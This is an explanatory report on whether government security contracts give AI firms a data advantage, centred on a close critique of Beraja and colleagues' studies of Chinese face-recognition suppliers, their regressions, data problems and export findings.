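# Government security contracts as a source of data advantage for AI firms

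## What can a security contract give an AI firm besides money?

Police forces, intelligence agencies, border services and armed forces buy AI systems from private firms, including face recognition for street cameras, software that sorts intelligence reports, and general-purpose language models like those behind ChatGPT. A security contract is an agreement by one of these bodies to pay a firm for AI products or services. Besides the payment, the firm may gain a data advantage, meaning that it can build better products than its rivals because it has data they cannot get. In economics, a spillover is an effect of government work on products or firms that the contract did not pay for. Whether security contracts produce large spillovers, and for whom, matters to competitors, people who use AI models, and regulators.

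*Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) explains how government data could help firms develop commercial AI, using the example of a firm that supplies face recognition to a city police department. The department gives the firm video from street cameras and perhaps photographs labelled with names. The firm trains one algorithm to follow a face from camera to camera, and another to match a face on video to a person in the police database. Its engineers later reuse the video, or an algorithm already trained on it, to build a product for shops that follows individual customers through the store and predicts what they will buy. This second product is a spillover from the one the police paid for.

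The firm in this example is hypothetical, but real police contracts resemble its own. Beraja and colleagues found one, signed in August 2018 with a municipal police department in Heilongjiang Province in China, that called for a system able to store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. The Russian company NtechLab also followed a similar path from security work to a commercial product. Moscow used its FindFace product in street-camera trials during protests in 2017 and the football World Cup in 2018, according to The Bell's *Moscow is expanding its use of face recognition technology*. In 2019 NtechLab agreed to supply its algorithm for analysing shoppers' age, gender, emotions and movements, according to Biometric Update's *NtechLab facial recognition tech being deployed for retail client flow analytics*. This sequence does not show that police video improved the retail product.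 NtechLab reportedly built new technology from scratch for Moscow's later citywide network instead of licensing the core of its existing security product, so the police and commercial systems may have less in common than one would guess.

### Training a model and using it

The benefit to the firm in the example depends on how it uses the video. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a modern AI model as a network of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. In training, the developer runs examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. For large general-purpose models, the first stage of training uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of data, such as a collection of X-rays, to make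 it better in that domain.

Inference is the use of a trained model. When an officer submits a photograph and the system returns a match, the model applies what it has already learned, and its weights need not change. The firm learns from that search only if it keeps the record and later trains on it. So a supplier can process large amounts of police data and end up with the same model it started with. In March 2026, The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* reported that language models on classified US systems could process secret material but were not trained on it.

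### What can carry over

The most direct benefit is data. Street video is valuable for training because it shows the same faces many times and from different angles, and a private firm has few other ways to collect it on that scale. Beraja and colleagues quote the founder of a leading Chinese AI company in 2019: "Government data are the biggest source of data for AI firms like us." The remark suggests that firms noticed the benefit, but it is weak evidence of how much the data improved any product.

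A firm that trains an algorithm on a government's data can keep the value of that data even if it can't keep the data itself. A police department might forbid its supplier to copy any video but still let it keep the weights of a model trained on that video. A consumer case shows the same mechanism. In 2021 the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, alleged that the photo-storage company Everalbum had extracted millions of faces from its users' pictures and combined them with public datasets to develop face recognition. Everalbum used the resulting technology in its own app and in services it sold to business customers, who never received the users' photographs. The proposed settlement required Everalbum to delete the models and algorithms as well as the pictures, because deleting only the pictures would have left the company with what it had learned from them.

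Skill in handling large datasets is harder to see. A firm that has to store, move and search video from thousands of cameras will write software and work out routines for using it. Its engineers can later apply both to a retail chain's cameras, even if the firm can't keep the police video. This is a form of learning by doing, and a contract clause about data ownership would not stop it.

Revenue from security contracts pays for staff and computers, and it can be most of a young company's income. Megvii, a Chinese face-recognition company, earned 73% of its revenue in the first half of 2019 from public safety and traffic management products sold to government agencies and other clients, according to The Star's *Alibaba-backed startup tests investors' appetite for AI security in Hong Kong* (2019). In the United States, Andrew Bowne, a military lawyer, surveyed 111 people at AI firms about the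 Pentagon as a customer and interviewed 15 of them for *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2023). Revenue and profit were the only attraction that all 15 discussed.

The same interviews give the best account of how a security contract can help a firm through its reputation. A manager at a large software corporation told Bowne that a Pentagon contract was worth more to the company than a retailer's contract of the same size, because the "stamp of approval" persuaded other customers to trust the company's security. The head of one start-up accepted very thin margins on defence work, expecting to earn ten times as much from commercial buyers who knew that the military found the technology useful. Another interviewee feared that a firm whose AI contributed to killing would be shut out of the commercial market. In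 the survey, however, 63% disagreed or strongly disagreed that defence contracts might harm their business, and 6% agreed or strongly agreed. These are managers' expectations, unsupported by sales figures.

Security clearances and approvals help a firm win work somewhat as reputation does, but mainly within government. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that by May 2026 the Pentagon had cleared eight companies' AI for networks that carry secret and more sensitive data. A firm without such approval cannot compete for that work, however good its model is.

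A firm can also learn what users need by working on a security contract. All of Bowne's interviewees considered contact with a system's users critical to building it well. A firm that has watched police officers struggle with false matches can use what it learned when it builds a system for shop guards. The Pentagon was not an especially good source of this knowledge, though. One chief executive complained of meeting military users once a month, whereas a commercial customer would talk every week or two. A chief executive at a start-up pointed out that the office buying the software was often not the one using it.

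### Shareable inputs and crowding out

These channels differ in whether a firm can use what it gains in several products at once, which strongly affects whether government work helps or hurts the commercial side. Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, start from the observation that an hour of an accountant's time can be used only once, while any number of firms or machines can use the same data at the same time. An algorithm trained on driving data can run in one car or in a million. Data and trained algorithms are therefore shareable inputs, meaning that a firm can put them into several products without using them up. Engineers' time is not shareable, since hours spent on a police system are unavailable for a commercial product.

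Moving staff and money to government work can thus reduce commercial output, an effect that economists call crowding out. Suppose that twenty engineers together release ten commercial products a year, and that a police contract takes eight of them. If output falls in proportion, the remaining twelve release six. Better data and algorithms would have to raise their productivity by two thirds just to bring the firm back to ten. (The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is what any spillover has to overcome.)

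The firm can use the contract money to hire, but because skilled people are scarce, this may only shift the shortage to other firms. Austan Goolsbee argued in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998) that most research spending is salaries and that the supply of researchers responds little to pay, so a significant part of extra government funding goes to higher wages. Firms without contracts then pay more for the same staff.

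Beraja and colleagues put the opposing forces into a small model. A firm's commercial output, q_c, depends on government data d_g, private data d_p, other shareable inputs s such as data-management software, and non-shareable inputs n_c such as the engineers assigned to commercial work:

q_c = F_c(d_g, d_p, s, n_c)

Now compare two otherwise identical firms whose contracts differ only in the amount of government data they provide. The difference in commercial output per unit of extra data is

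Δq_c/Δd_g = ∂F_c/∂d_g + (∂F_c/∂d_p)(Δd_p/Δd_g) + (∂F_c/∂s)(Δs/Δd_g) + (∂F_c/∂n_c)(Δn_c/Δd_g)

The first term is the direct benefit of the data, or of algorithms trained on it. The private-data term is negative if the firm collects less data of its own because the government's data is sufficient. The term in s captures learning by doing and is usually positive. The last term is crowding out, which is negative when the contract pulls engineers away from commercial products. Theory does not determine the sign of the sum, so only measurement can establish it for a given industry. The sum is positive if shareable inputs matter a lot. It can be zero if private data would have worked just as well, and negative if the police work takes up enough staff.

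### More output, a lead, or dominance

If researchers do find that a firm gains from security contracts, people tend to confuse three claims about the gain: that the contracts raise the firm's output, that they give it a lead over its rivals, and that they let it dominate a market.

To show that a contract raised a firm's output, a researcher needs to know what the firm would have produced without the contract, or without the data that came with it. Agencies tend to pick firms that are already good, so simply comparing suppliers with other firms is misleading. A better design follows firms before and after they win contracts, and compares those that gained a lot of data with those that gained little. The study that counts Chinese firms' products does this with police contracts.

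A firm can double its output without gaining a lead, because rivals with similar contracts may improve too. In the Chinese data, 1,095 face-recognition firms had received at least one government contract, so having one was hardly exclusive. A researcher could test for a lead by comparing competing products' errors on the same images, or their prices and release dates, and then tracing any difference to data that rivals could not obtain. Extra data also tends to be worth less the more a firm already has. Jones and Tonetti cite research on Amazon's sales forecasts in which accuracy for a product improved with the square root of the number of weeks of data, so doubling the improvement would take four times the data.

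Dominance also requires a large market share that lasts, rivals that leave or never enter, and customers who stay when prices rise because switching is costly. In theory, data can lead to dominance. In Jones and Tonetti's simplest model, output is Y = D^η × L, where D is data, L is labour and η, a positive number, measures how much data matters. Doubling labour alone doubles output, but doubling labour and data together multiplies it by 2^(1+η), which is more than two, so size is an advantage. Sales also generate new data, which improves the product and brings more sales. But Jones and Tonetti assume that returns to data continue without limit, and they acknowledge other work suggesting that these returns level off. Even if more data keeps improving a product, a shop may prefer a slightly less accurate system that costs half as much.

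In *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data*, Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz (2021) move easily from a claim about firms' data to one about national leadership. They hypothesize that surveillance gives Chinese firms more data, that the data improves AI and with it surveillance, and that China might become the overall leader in AI if large datasets prove decisive. They weigh this against the harm that censorship does to research. Their comparison between countries rests largely on counts of publications, where China led in total but trailed in high-quality work. These counts are little evidence of whose face recognition makes fewer mistakes, and no evidence of who sells more of it.

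### Why the difference matters

For competition policy, a contract that only makes a firm more productive is good, but one that gives the firm data nobody else can get is more troubling. Beraja and colleagues caution that such a contract could discourage new firms from entering the market. A police department choosing a camera system would then also be shaping the civilian market, probably without meaning to.

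A security contract can also affect how a firm's models behave, because a large customer can ask for more than software. Anthropic refused to allow its Claude models to be used for mass surveillance or the development of autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*. The more a company's commercial success depends on security work, the more business it stands to lose by refusing such uses.

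The government can also come to depend on the firm. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, reported that defence leaders had realised how indispensable Anthropic was and how exposed they would be if they lost access to it. A government that depends on a supplier in this way also has to decide how strictly to test and regulate it.

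## Do contracts that bring more surveillance data lead to more commercial products?

Chinese face-recognition firms released more commercial software after winning security contracts in places with many surveillance cameras than after winning them in places with few. Beraja and colleagues estimate the difference at about 1.9 products over three years, or a fifth of what the average firm had released before its contract. Their paper and a companion study of political unrest, "AI-tocracy", were the first to show that government purchases of AI software have important spillovers into commercial AI. The result depends on several measurements, some much more reliable than others.

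### Keeping the firm and the contract the same

The model behind the study is the one described earlier, with two additions. A firm that has won a contract produces commercial software according to

q_c = F_c(d_g, d_p, s, n_c; X, C)

The function F_c turns four inputs into commercial output (q_c). As before, the inputs are government data (d_g), private data (d_p), other shareable inputs (s) and non-shareable ones such as engineers' time (n_c). X is the firm's own characteristics, such as its productivity. C is everything about the contract apart from its data, including any political connections it brings. A second function of the same form describes the firm's government software, with the same d_g, d_p and s but separate staff and equipment (n_g).

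The direct effect of extra government data covers reuse of both the data and the algorithms trained on it. Beraja and colleagues do not try to separate the two, so a firm that returned every video but kept its algorithm would still show the effect. The main estimate also includes the indirect effects through d_p, s and n_c.

To estimate this total properly, a researcher needs to compare firms with the same X and C but different d_g. X differs if cities with many cameras hire better firms, and C differs if their contracts also lead to wealthier customers. In either case, some of the apparent benefit of data would come from that difference.

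### Firms, contracts and cameras

The study covers 7,837 firms, nearly every active Chinese firm that makes face recognition. Most of the names come from Tianyancha, a company database that draws on official records. Some firms, such as Yitu, specialise in face recognition. Others are hardware makers such as Hikvision, or AI units inside large technology groups such as Baidu.

The contracts come from the Ministry of Finance's procurement database, which holds 2,997,105 contracts from all levels of Chinese government between 2013 and 2019. Public security agencies issued 410,510 of them. Besides police departments, these agencies include border control, national security units, offices for "stability maintenance" and some "smart city" departments. The researchers matched contracts to their list of firms and found 28,023 with at least one face-recognition supplier.

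The data on products come from a government register. Chinese firms must register new software and major upgrades with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, so the register shows what each firm released and when. It seems thorough, since all 103 software releases listed in Megvii's share prospectus were in the data.

The register does not sort products by type of customer, so Beraja and colleagues labelled 13,000 products by hand and trained a neural network to label the rest from their descriptions. The network sorted products into government software (a system for monitoring main roads, for example), commercial software (a "visual recognition system for smart retail") and general software with no clear customer, which does not count as commercial. It also separated AI products from software that stores, moves or manages data.

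There was no record of how much video each firm received, so the researchers counted cameras instead. They used 5,837 contracts in which prefectures, the districts one level below a province, bought surveillance cameras. For each AI contract, they added up the cameras the prefecture had bought by the contract date and divided by its population. They classed a contract as data-rich if the prefecture was above the median on this measure and data-scarce if it was below. Dividing by population makes some sense for face recognition, because a denser network of cameras records each face more often.

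### The regression

Because agencies tend to hire successful firms, the study looks only at firms that won security contracts and compares those whose first contract was data-rich with those whose first contract was data-scarce. The equation is

y_it = Σ_T β1_T · T_it · Data_i + Σ_T β2_T · T_it + α_t + γ_i + ε_it

Its terms are as follows.

- y_it is the total number of commercial products that firm i had released by half-year t.
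- T_it is a set of switches that mark the time before or since the firm's first contract. The switch for T = 6, for instance, is 1 when the firm is six half-years past its contract and 0 otherwise.
- Data_i is 1 if that first contract was data-rich and 0 if it was data-scarce.
- β2_T is the change in a firm's output at time T around a data-scarce contract, and β1_T is the additional change if the contract was data-rich. The researchers are interested in β1_T.
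- α_t absorbs whatever affected all the firms in a given half-year, such as a national policy to promote AI.
- γ_i is a separate constant for each firm. It absorbs everything about the firm that stays the same over time, whether or not anyone can observe it.
- ε_it is what remains unexplained. The researchers allow it to be correlated among firms with the same parent company, which is a cautious choice.

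Economists call this a triple-difference design. It compares each firm before and after its contract, firms that have had a contract for different lengths of time, and data-rich with data-scarce contracts. Every firm in the comparison has a security contract, so the way agencies choose firms for security contracts in general doesn't bias the results. But the design assumes that, apart from factors the researchers control for, firms with data-rich contracts would have grown like firms with data-scarce ones without the extra data.

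### What happened after the contracts

The estimates for commercial software, measured against the half-year before the contract, are these:

| Half-years since first contract | Rise after a data-scarce contract | Additional rise if data-rich | Standard error of the additional rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 1.66 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 2.22 | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 3.12 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
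| 4 | 4.02 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 4.86 | 1.21 | 0.52 |
| 6 | 5.81 | 1.86 | 0.55 |

If two firms had each released nine commercial products when they won their first security contracts, one data-scarce and the other data-rich, then three years later the firm with the data-scarce contract would have released 5.8 more products and the firm with the data-rich contract 7.7 more (5.8 + 1.9), leaving aside changes common to the whole industry. The second firm would therefore have had about three quarters of its increase even with a data-scarce contract.

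The 5.8 products include the benefits of the contract money, experience and reputation, and probably some growth that would have happened without any contract. They also include the benefit of whatever data a data-scarce contract provides, since even a prefecture with few cameras has some video and perhaps a database of faces. The 1.9 products therefore measure the value of more data over less, and the total contribution of government data could be larger. Still, the table gives little support to the idea that data is the main benefit a firm gets from a security contract.

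The additional rise is also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval at three years runs from roughly 0.8 to 2.9 products. Of the seven estimates in the table, only those at one year, two and a half years and three years differ significantly from zero at the 5% level. The estimate at eighteen months is lower than the one at one year and is not significant even at the 10% level. These results are consistent with an advantage that builds up slowly, but the evidence for a sizeable effect comes mostly from the last year.

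Government software also rose, by 2.9 more products after data-rich contracts than after data-scarce ones. So the extra work for the state did not crowd out enough commercial work to cancel the commercial gain. Some of the additional government products may simply be what the contracts required. Bombardini (2021), in *Discussion of Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021)*, asked whether data-rich contracts were larger and required more separate pieces of software.

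Beraja and colleagues express the two gains as 20.2% for commercial software and 51.9% for government software. The first figure matches their summary table, in which the average firm had 9.4 commercial products before its first security contract. The second doesn't match, because the same table gives an average of 7.8 government products, and the government gain of 2.9 is 37% of that. Dividing 2.9 by 5.6, the estimated rise in government software after a data-scarce contract, gives almost 52%, so the two percentages may have different bases. Calculated the same way, the commercial gain would be about 32%. The product counts are safer to use than either percentage.

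Bombardini interpreted the commercial effect as about one additional product on a base of ten, and thought even this was very large. She pointed out that if output rises in proportion to inputs, the data is worth as much to the firm as a 10% subsidy.

### Money, reputation, local wealth and political ties

A prefecture with many cameras may be a better client for reasons unrelated to video, most obviously wealth. In the January 2022 version of the paper by Beraja and colleagues, output per person was about 68,500 yuan in prefectures whose provinces had spent more on surveillance before 2015, and 49,100 yuan in those whose provinces had spent less. A firm that wins a police contract in a rich city may find more shops and banks that want face recognition.

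The researchers controlled for this by combining local output per person, the contract's monetary value and the type of work it required into one index, and letting firms with different index values follow different paths over time. To measure the type of work, they compared the wording of each contract with that of contracts from other government bodies. The estimates hardly changed. In their August 2020 draft, Beraja and colleagues also compared descriptions of the government software that firms produced after the two kinds of contract, and found almost no difference. This makes it less likely that data-rich contracts simply involved more advanced work.

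A contract from a well-equipped police force might also impress other customers. To test this, the researchers looked at subsidiaries whose parent company had already won a government contract through another subsidiary. Customers presumably already knew that the corporate group was competent, so a further contract should add little to its reputation, while the data would be just as useful. Data-rich contracts still had a significantly larger effect among these subsidiaries. The test reduces the role of reputation but may not eliminate it, since a first contract with a large city could still help a little-known subsidiary.

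Political ties are harder to measure. Beijing and Shanghai have many cameras and a great deal of political power, so Beraja and colleagues dropped all contracts with those two governments. In a separate test, they dropped contracts between firms and governments in the firms' home provinces, where managers are most likely to know officials. They report that the second exclusion did not affect the findings and that the first left them "qualitatively unchanged", which means the effect stayed positive but its size may have changed.

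The controls also cannot remove the effect of later contracts. The study classifies a firm by its first contract only, because later contracts depend partly on how well the firm did with the first. If a data-rich first contract leads to more contracts, the money and data from those also contribute to the 1.9 products. Prefectures in high-surveillance provinces issued an average of 105 contracts each, compared with 57 for the other prefectures, so firms there probably had more opportunities for repeat business.

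### Did the better firms get the better data?

Firms with data-rich contracts were stronger to begin with. In the published summary table, their average founding year is 2007.5, compared with 2010.0 for firms with data-scarce contracts. On average, they also had more capital ($35.3 million against $19.9 million) and had released more products before their first contract (27.4 against 21.2).

The firm constants in the regression remove fixed differences of this kind, but stronger firms may also grow faster. Beraja and colleagues therefore built an index of firm quality from age, capital, funding rounds and earlier software, and let firms with different scores follow different paths over time. The result was about the same. They also found similar gains among firms above and below the median score.

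They also checked whether the two groups were already diverging before the contracts, and none of the three pre-contract estimates is significant. The estimate for two years before the contract is 0.63 products with a standard error of 0.54, which is too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference. Its positive sign is reassuring, though, because it means that firms with data-rich contracts were, if anything, losing ground slightly as the contract approached, so a continuation of that trend would not produce the later gain.

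One of the paper's arguments against selection fails. The researchers also tested the effect by defining data-rich contracts as those from any public security agency and data-scarce contracts as those from other public bodies, such as schools and state banks, and they found it again. They argue in a footnote that firm quality cannot explain both results because it runs in opposite directions in the two comparisons. They report that firms with security contracts had more capital than firms with other contracts ($40 million against $13 million), while firms in high-camera prefectures had less than firms in low-camera ones ($13 million against $61 million).

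The published summary table contradicts the footnote. In both comparisons, the firms that got more data were better funded, with $26.4 million against $4.1 million in the first and $35.3 million against $19.9 million in the second. Age and earlier software follow the same pattern. The footnote's figures appear in the 2020 draft by Beraja and colleagues and were probably left over when the researchers revised the table. The mistake does not affect the regressions, but finding the effect under both definitions is no longer evidence against selection, because the same kind of selection could explain both results.

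Among contracts with bidding records, those in prefectures with more cameras attracted more bidders (p = 0.05) and lower bids. The result for lower bids is only suggestive, because in the draft its p-value is 0.13 when the researchers compare bids by the same firm. The draft presents the bids as evidence that firms expected to profit from the data, which might well lead them to accept a lower price from the police. But a firm might also bid low to get established in a rich city. The published paper mentions the same bids as a sign that firms sort themselves into data-rich contracts, which would make it harder to tell whether the data itself led to more commercial products.

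Bombardini raised one alternative that she thought the paper had not addressed, which is that prefectures that make heavy use of cameras may choose firms with better growth potential. For example, two start-ups might have the same age, capital and number of products, but one has just hired an excellent research team. A police department that knows a lot about surveillance technology might notice this and choose that firm. The firm then grows faster, and in the regression that growth looks like an effect of the department's cameras. Controlling for past performance cannot fix this, because the two firms had the same record. The larger number of bidders makes this explanation more plausible, since it gives those departments more firms to choose from.

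Comparing winners with firms that narrowly lost the same contracts would be a stronger test. The procurement database records losing bids for some contracts.

### How much do cameras reveal about data?

The count of cameras is an indirect measure of the data a supplier receives, because it leaves out older cameras and does not show whether the police gave the supplier their video, for how long, or on what terms. Bombardini asked whether the Chinese government restricts the use of data from its contracts. The published paper acknowledges that legal or technical limits may exist, but argues that an algorithm trained on the data could still be used in commercial products. This is reasonable, but the study does not observe the algorithms either.

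The decision to divide the number of cameras by population also puzzled Bombardini. Suppose Harbin, with 10.6 million people, has 100,000 cameras and Daqing, with 2.9 million, has 50,000. Daqing then has almost twice as many cameras per person, so its contracts count as richer in data, even though Harbin's police collect far more video of far more people. She had expected a measure of total images, such as cameras multiplied by population, perhaps adjusted for the area the cameras have to cover. The published paper justifies its measure on the grounds that seeing the same face repeatedly is valuable. It also finds much the same result using the number of cameras alone, which partly answers her objection.

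Random errors in the camera count would misclassify some contracts as data-rich or data-scarce, and the true effect would probably be larger than 1.9. Errors correlated with wealth or skilled officials could bias the estimate in either direction.

The January 2022 appendix by Beraja and colleagues raises further doubts about the numbers. It reports 10.6 cameras per million residents for first data-rich contracts and 0.14 for first data-scarce ones, a strong contrast of 75 to 1. But both levels are hard to believe, because the same paper's chart of government camera purchases starts at 755,134 in 2014, more than 500 for every million people in China. Either the units are mislabelled or the prefecture records miss most of the cameras.

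The same appendix table lists 308 first contracts with security agencies, 137 of them data-rich and 103 data-scarce. The main summary table has 919 firms whose first contract was with a security agency, 387 of them data-rich and 532 data-scarce. The notes to the tables do not explain the difference. Some percentages in the appendix table match those in the 2020 draft, so the table may use an older classification of contracts. The estimates of 1.9 and 2.9 products are the same in the draft and the published paper, which suggests that the revisions changed the descriptions of the sample but not the regressions. Even so, readers cannot tell from the tables how many firms the main result is based on.

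### Direct use or learning?

If the extra products do come from the data, the firm may have reused the data or algorithms, or it may have become better at handling large datasets. Beraja and colleagues found that firms with data-rich contracts also released more software for storing, moving and managing data, which is consistent with the second explanation. They then controlled for how much of this software each firm had produced before its contract, as a proxy for how much it could gain from such learning. The estimated effect on commercial products barely changed, and they concluded that direct reuse is important.

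The test is indirect because a firm's earlier software shows whether it already knew how to manage data, but may not show how much it learned from the contract. A firm with no data-management software before 2016 could have learned everything while carrying out the contract. The effect on video face recognition is better evidence that data mattered, because this software needs the most training data and firms released significantly more of it after data-rich contracts.

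Oddly, however, commercial and government software rose together, without the delay one would expect if engineers had to finish a police system before adapting it for shops. Bombardini described the results as suggesting "100% immediate shareability" between the two. This would be explained if firms could use the data for both immediately, or if they were expanding in every direction for some other reason. She suggested dividing the firms by how easily their products could share police data, with medical software as an example of a different use, and testing whether firms that already had plenty of data gained less. Either would test the mechanism more directly than the split by firm quality does.

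### Products without sales

The study measures output by the number of registered products, so a face-recognition system that a thousand shops install counts the same as one that nobody buys. Beraja and colleagues show that firms with more software tend to have a higher market value, but they could not observe profits, and they do not measure revenue, market share or accuracy. The effect remains when they count only new products and major upgrades, so small updates are not inflating it.

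The labels add some uncertainty. On test data, the network identified the type of customer with a median accuracy of 72%, compared with 98% for a product's function. In the worst case, the extra data would have led only to government software, and the network would have mislabelled part of it as commercial. To create the whole commercial effect, it would have had to mislabel 1.9 of 4.8 products, or about 40%. That is well above its overall error rate of 28%, and the researchers report that it was very accurate on government software and tended to put doubtful commercial products in the general category. The result also held under stricter thresholds for accepting a label. Mislabelling therefore can't account for the whole effect, though it could change its size.

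The commercial category is also broader than the example of a camera system for shops suggests. In the January 2022 appendix by Beraja and colleagues, the words most typical of the category include "mobile phone", "app" and "mobile game", so some of the additional products may have little to do with recognising faces on video.

In their most ambitious claim, Beraja and colleagues suggest that government data contributed to the rise of Chinese firms as global leaders in face recognition. But their evidence compares Chinese firms only with one another. The firms' rise coincided with a large increase in government purchases of cameras and AI, but Chinese AI firms also received subsidies and other support in those years. The study is good evidence that more police data helped some firms release more products, but much weaker evidence that this data explains the industry's global position.

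### Replication

Others can check much of this because Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) posted a public replication package with the data and code for the paper's tables and figures. The bibliographic database IDEAS lists dozens of works that cite the paper, many from 2025 and 2026, but none has a title identifying it as a replication or comment. Someone who reran the code could establish which firms are in the main sample and try Bombardini's measure of total images. But a researcher would need the contracts' data clauses or the firms' cooperation to find out how much police video reached the firms' engineers.

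## Does buying AI for political control also help firms sell at home and abroad?

The Chinese police forces in the study of data-rich contracts might have wanted face recognition for any purpose, such as catching thieves or managing traffic. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) argue that local officials buy it to control political unrest, that it works, and that the purchases help suppliers develop commercial software and start exporting. If they are right, an autocratic government's desire for control and the growth of its AI industry reinforce each other. The evidence is much better for some steps in this argument than for others.

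### Police buy more after unrest

The researchers measured unrest with GDELT, a database that automatically extracts events from news reports around the world. They found 9,267 local events in China between 2014 and 2020, which fall into protests, demands (for a change of policy, for example) and threats (such as a threat to boycott). They combined these with police contracts for face recognition and estimated

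AI_i,t+1 = β · Unrest_it + α_t + γ_i + δ_t · X_i + ε_it

AI_i,t+1 is the amount of face recognition that police in prefecture i buy in the quarter after t, and Unrest_it is the number of unrest events there in quarter t. As in the earlier study, α_t and γ_i are constants, here with one α_t for each quarter and one γ_i for each prefecture. X_i represents local conditions such as output, population and government revenue, whose influence can change over time.

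When unrest rose by one standard deviation, AI purchases rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. In raw counts, 18 more unrest events in a quarter were associated with about 0.7 more contracts in the next, compared with an average of 1.7. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest, and the association faded after a quarter, which is consistent with officials responding to events. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after buying AI, they were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new hires had desk jobs. This suggests that they used the technology rather than buying it just for show.

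### Why use the weather?

Timing alone can't rule out a common cause. A factory boom, for example, could bring both labour disputes and more money for the police. To isolate unrest unrelated to local budgets, the researchers used the weather, since a thunderstorm can keep people off the streets. Economists call such a variable an instrument. It predicts part of the variation in unrest, and the researchers used only that part to estimate the effect on purchases.

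The researchers began with 18 weather variables, from fog to wind speed. They combined these with one another and with whether unrest had occurred elsewhere in China on the same day, because rain makes no difference when nobody wants to protest. They then used an algorithm called LASSO to select the combinations that best predicted local unrest. The top predictor was thunder on a day with unrest elsewhere.

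With this instrument, the estimated effect on purchases was 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations, almost double the simple estimate. But the method splits the data at random, and the published figure comes from a single split. Across 100 splits, the median estimate was 0.24, which is fairly close to the simple estimate. The published figure is probably larger because of chance in how the data were split.

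An instrument must affect the outcome only through the variable of interest. In *Rain, rain, go away*, Mellon reviewed 289 studies that use weather as an instrument. He argues that weather probably affects most outcomes by several routes, because researchers have used it to predict so many different things. According to a summary by PoliSciData, he also found that plausible direct effects of weather are often large enough to overturn published results. In China, a storm might damage police equipment or reduce tax revenue, and either could change what the police buy.

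Beraja and colleagues have a partial answer. They controlled for local income and revenue, and they found that weather alone, without the information about unrest elsewhere, did not predict purchases. However, weather alone did not strongly predict unrest either. The instrument therefore depends heavily on unrest in other prefectures, which is less obviously random than weather.

### Does face recognition reduce unrest?

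Police buy more AI where there is more unrest, so a simple comparison of places would make the technology look useless. The researchers asked instead whether weather that favours unrest has less effect where the police already have more AI:

Unrest_it = β1 · Stock_i,t−1 + β2 · Weather_it + β3 · (Weather_it × Stock_i,t−1) + controls

Stock_i,t−1 is all the face recognition the prefecture's police had bought by the previous quarter. Weather_it is the amount of unrest expected from the LASSO predictors. If AI suppresses unrest, β3 should be negative.

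One standard deviation more of favourable weather raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations in a prefecture with an average stock of AI, and by 0.69, about a quarter less, in a prefecture with one standard deviation more AI. Where police had bought both AI and cameras, the increase was more than halved, but cameras alone had no such effect. The estimated reduction of 0.23 from AI is not very precise (its standard error is 0.12), and its significance at the 5% level depends on the controls.

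Police purchases of AI are not random, even if the weather is. A prefecture with a lot of AI may also have a competent government that settles grievances before people protest. As a placebo test, the researchers looked at face recognition bought by public bodies other than the police, such as hospitals, schools and state banks. If AI purchases were only a sign of good government, these purchases should also have gone with less unrest, but the estimate was −0.04 and not statistically significant.

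The placebo is useful but less decisive than it looks. The police and placebo estimates differ by 0.18, and if they are independent, that difference has a standard error of about 0.12, so it could easily be due to chance. The researchers also found that past unrest did not change the effect of the weather, and that the main result held after controlling for police hiring. They did not measure other local means of control. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* describes how the Communist Party relies on a dense network of neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations. A prefecture that invests in AI may well invest in these too.

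### What the suppliers produced

*AI-tocracy* tracks firms before and after their first politically motivated police contract, using firms with no contract as the comparison. A contract counts as politically motivated if the prefecture had above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Two years after the contract, the winners had released about 10 more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. About five of these were commercial, three or four were for government, and the rest had no clear customer. Classifying contracts by unrest predicted from the weather, instead of actual unrest, gave similar totals, with just under four commercial products.

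Firms that win any public contract in a restive prefecture might do better afterwards, perhaps because only well-connected firms get one. The researchers therefore compared police contracts with contracts from other public bodies in equally restive prefectures. The table gives the number of additional products two years after a police contract, with standard errors in brackets.

| How unrest is measured | Controls for firm size and contract value | All software | Commercial software |
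|---|---|---|---|
| Reported events | No | 9.8 (3.4) | 5.5 (2.2) |
| Reported events | Yes | 4.0 (3.8) | 2.0 (1.6) |
| Predicted from weather | No | 7.5 (1.9) | 3.2 (1.0) |
| Predicted from weather | Yes | 4.1 (1.7) | 1.6 (0.6) |

The controls cut the advantage of police contracts by about half or more, and with reported unrest it is no longer significant. The researchers point out that controlling for contract value removes the effect of money, which is one way a contract helps a firm. That is a fair defence if the question is whether police contracts help firms. The lower rows are more informative about whether the contracts help by providing data, and they suggest an advantage of about two commercial products.

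The political motive appears to matter little. The researchers compared police contracts that followed unrest, which they treated as politically motivated, with other police contracts, and found that the political ones led to at least as much commercial software. They were looking for crowding out, in which officials in a tense city demand so much special work that the supplier neglects its other customers, and found no sign of it. A police force worried about theft would therefore probably help its supplier as much as one worried about dissent.

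### Becoming an exporter

Firms whose first contract came from the police in a restive prefecture were 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points more likely to start exporting than firms whose first contract there came from another public body. Beraja and colleagues describe this as a tripling and treat exports as a sign that the firms had reached the technological frontier.

The export finding is the weakest of the main results. The data include only 176 export deals among all 7,837 face-recognition firms. Of the firms that won a politically motivated contract, just 1% exported between 2014 and 2021, which is probably no more than a dozen or so companies. The estimated increase can exceed three percentage points in that group only because the regression weights each firm by its number of subsidiaries. The estimate therefore depends largely on a few big corporate groups, which have many other advantages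 in selling abroad.

### Did other firms lose out?

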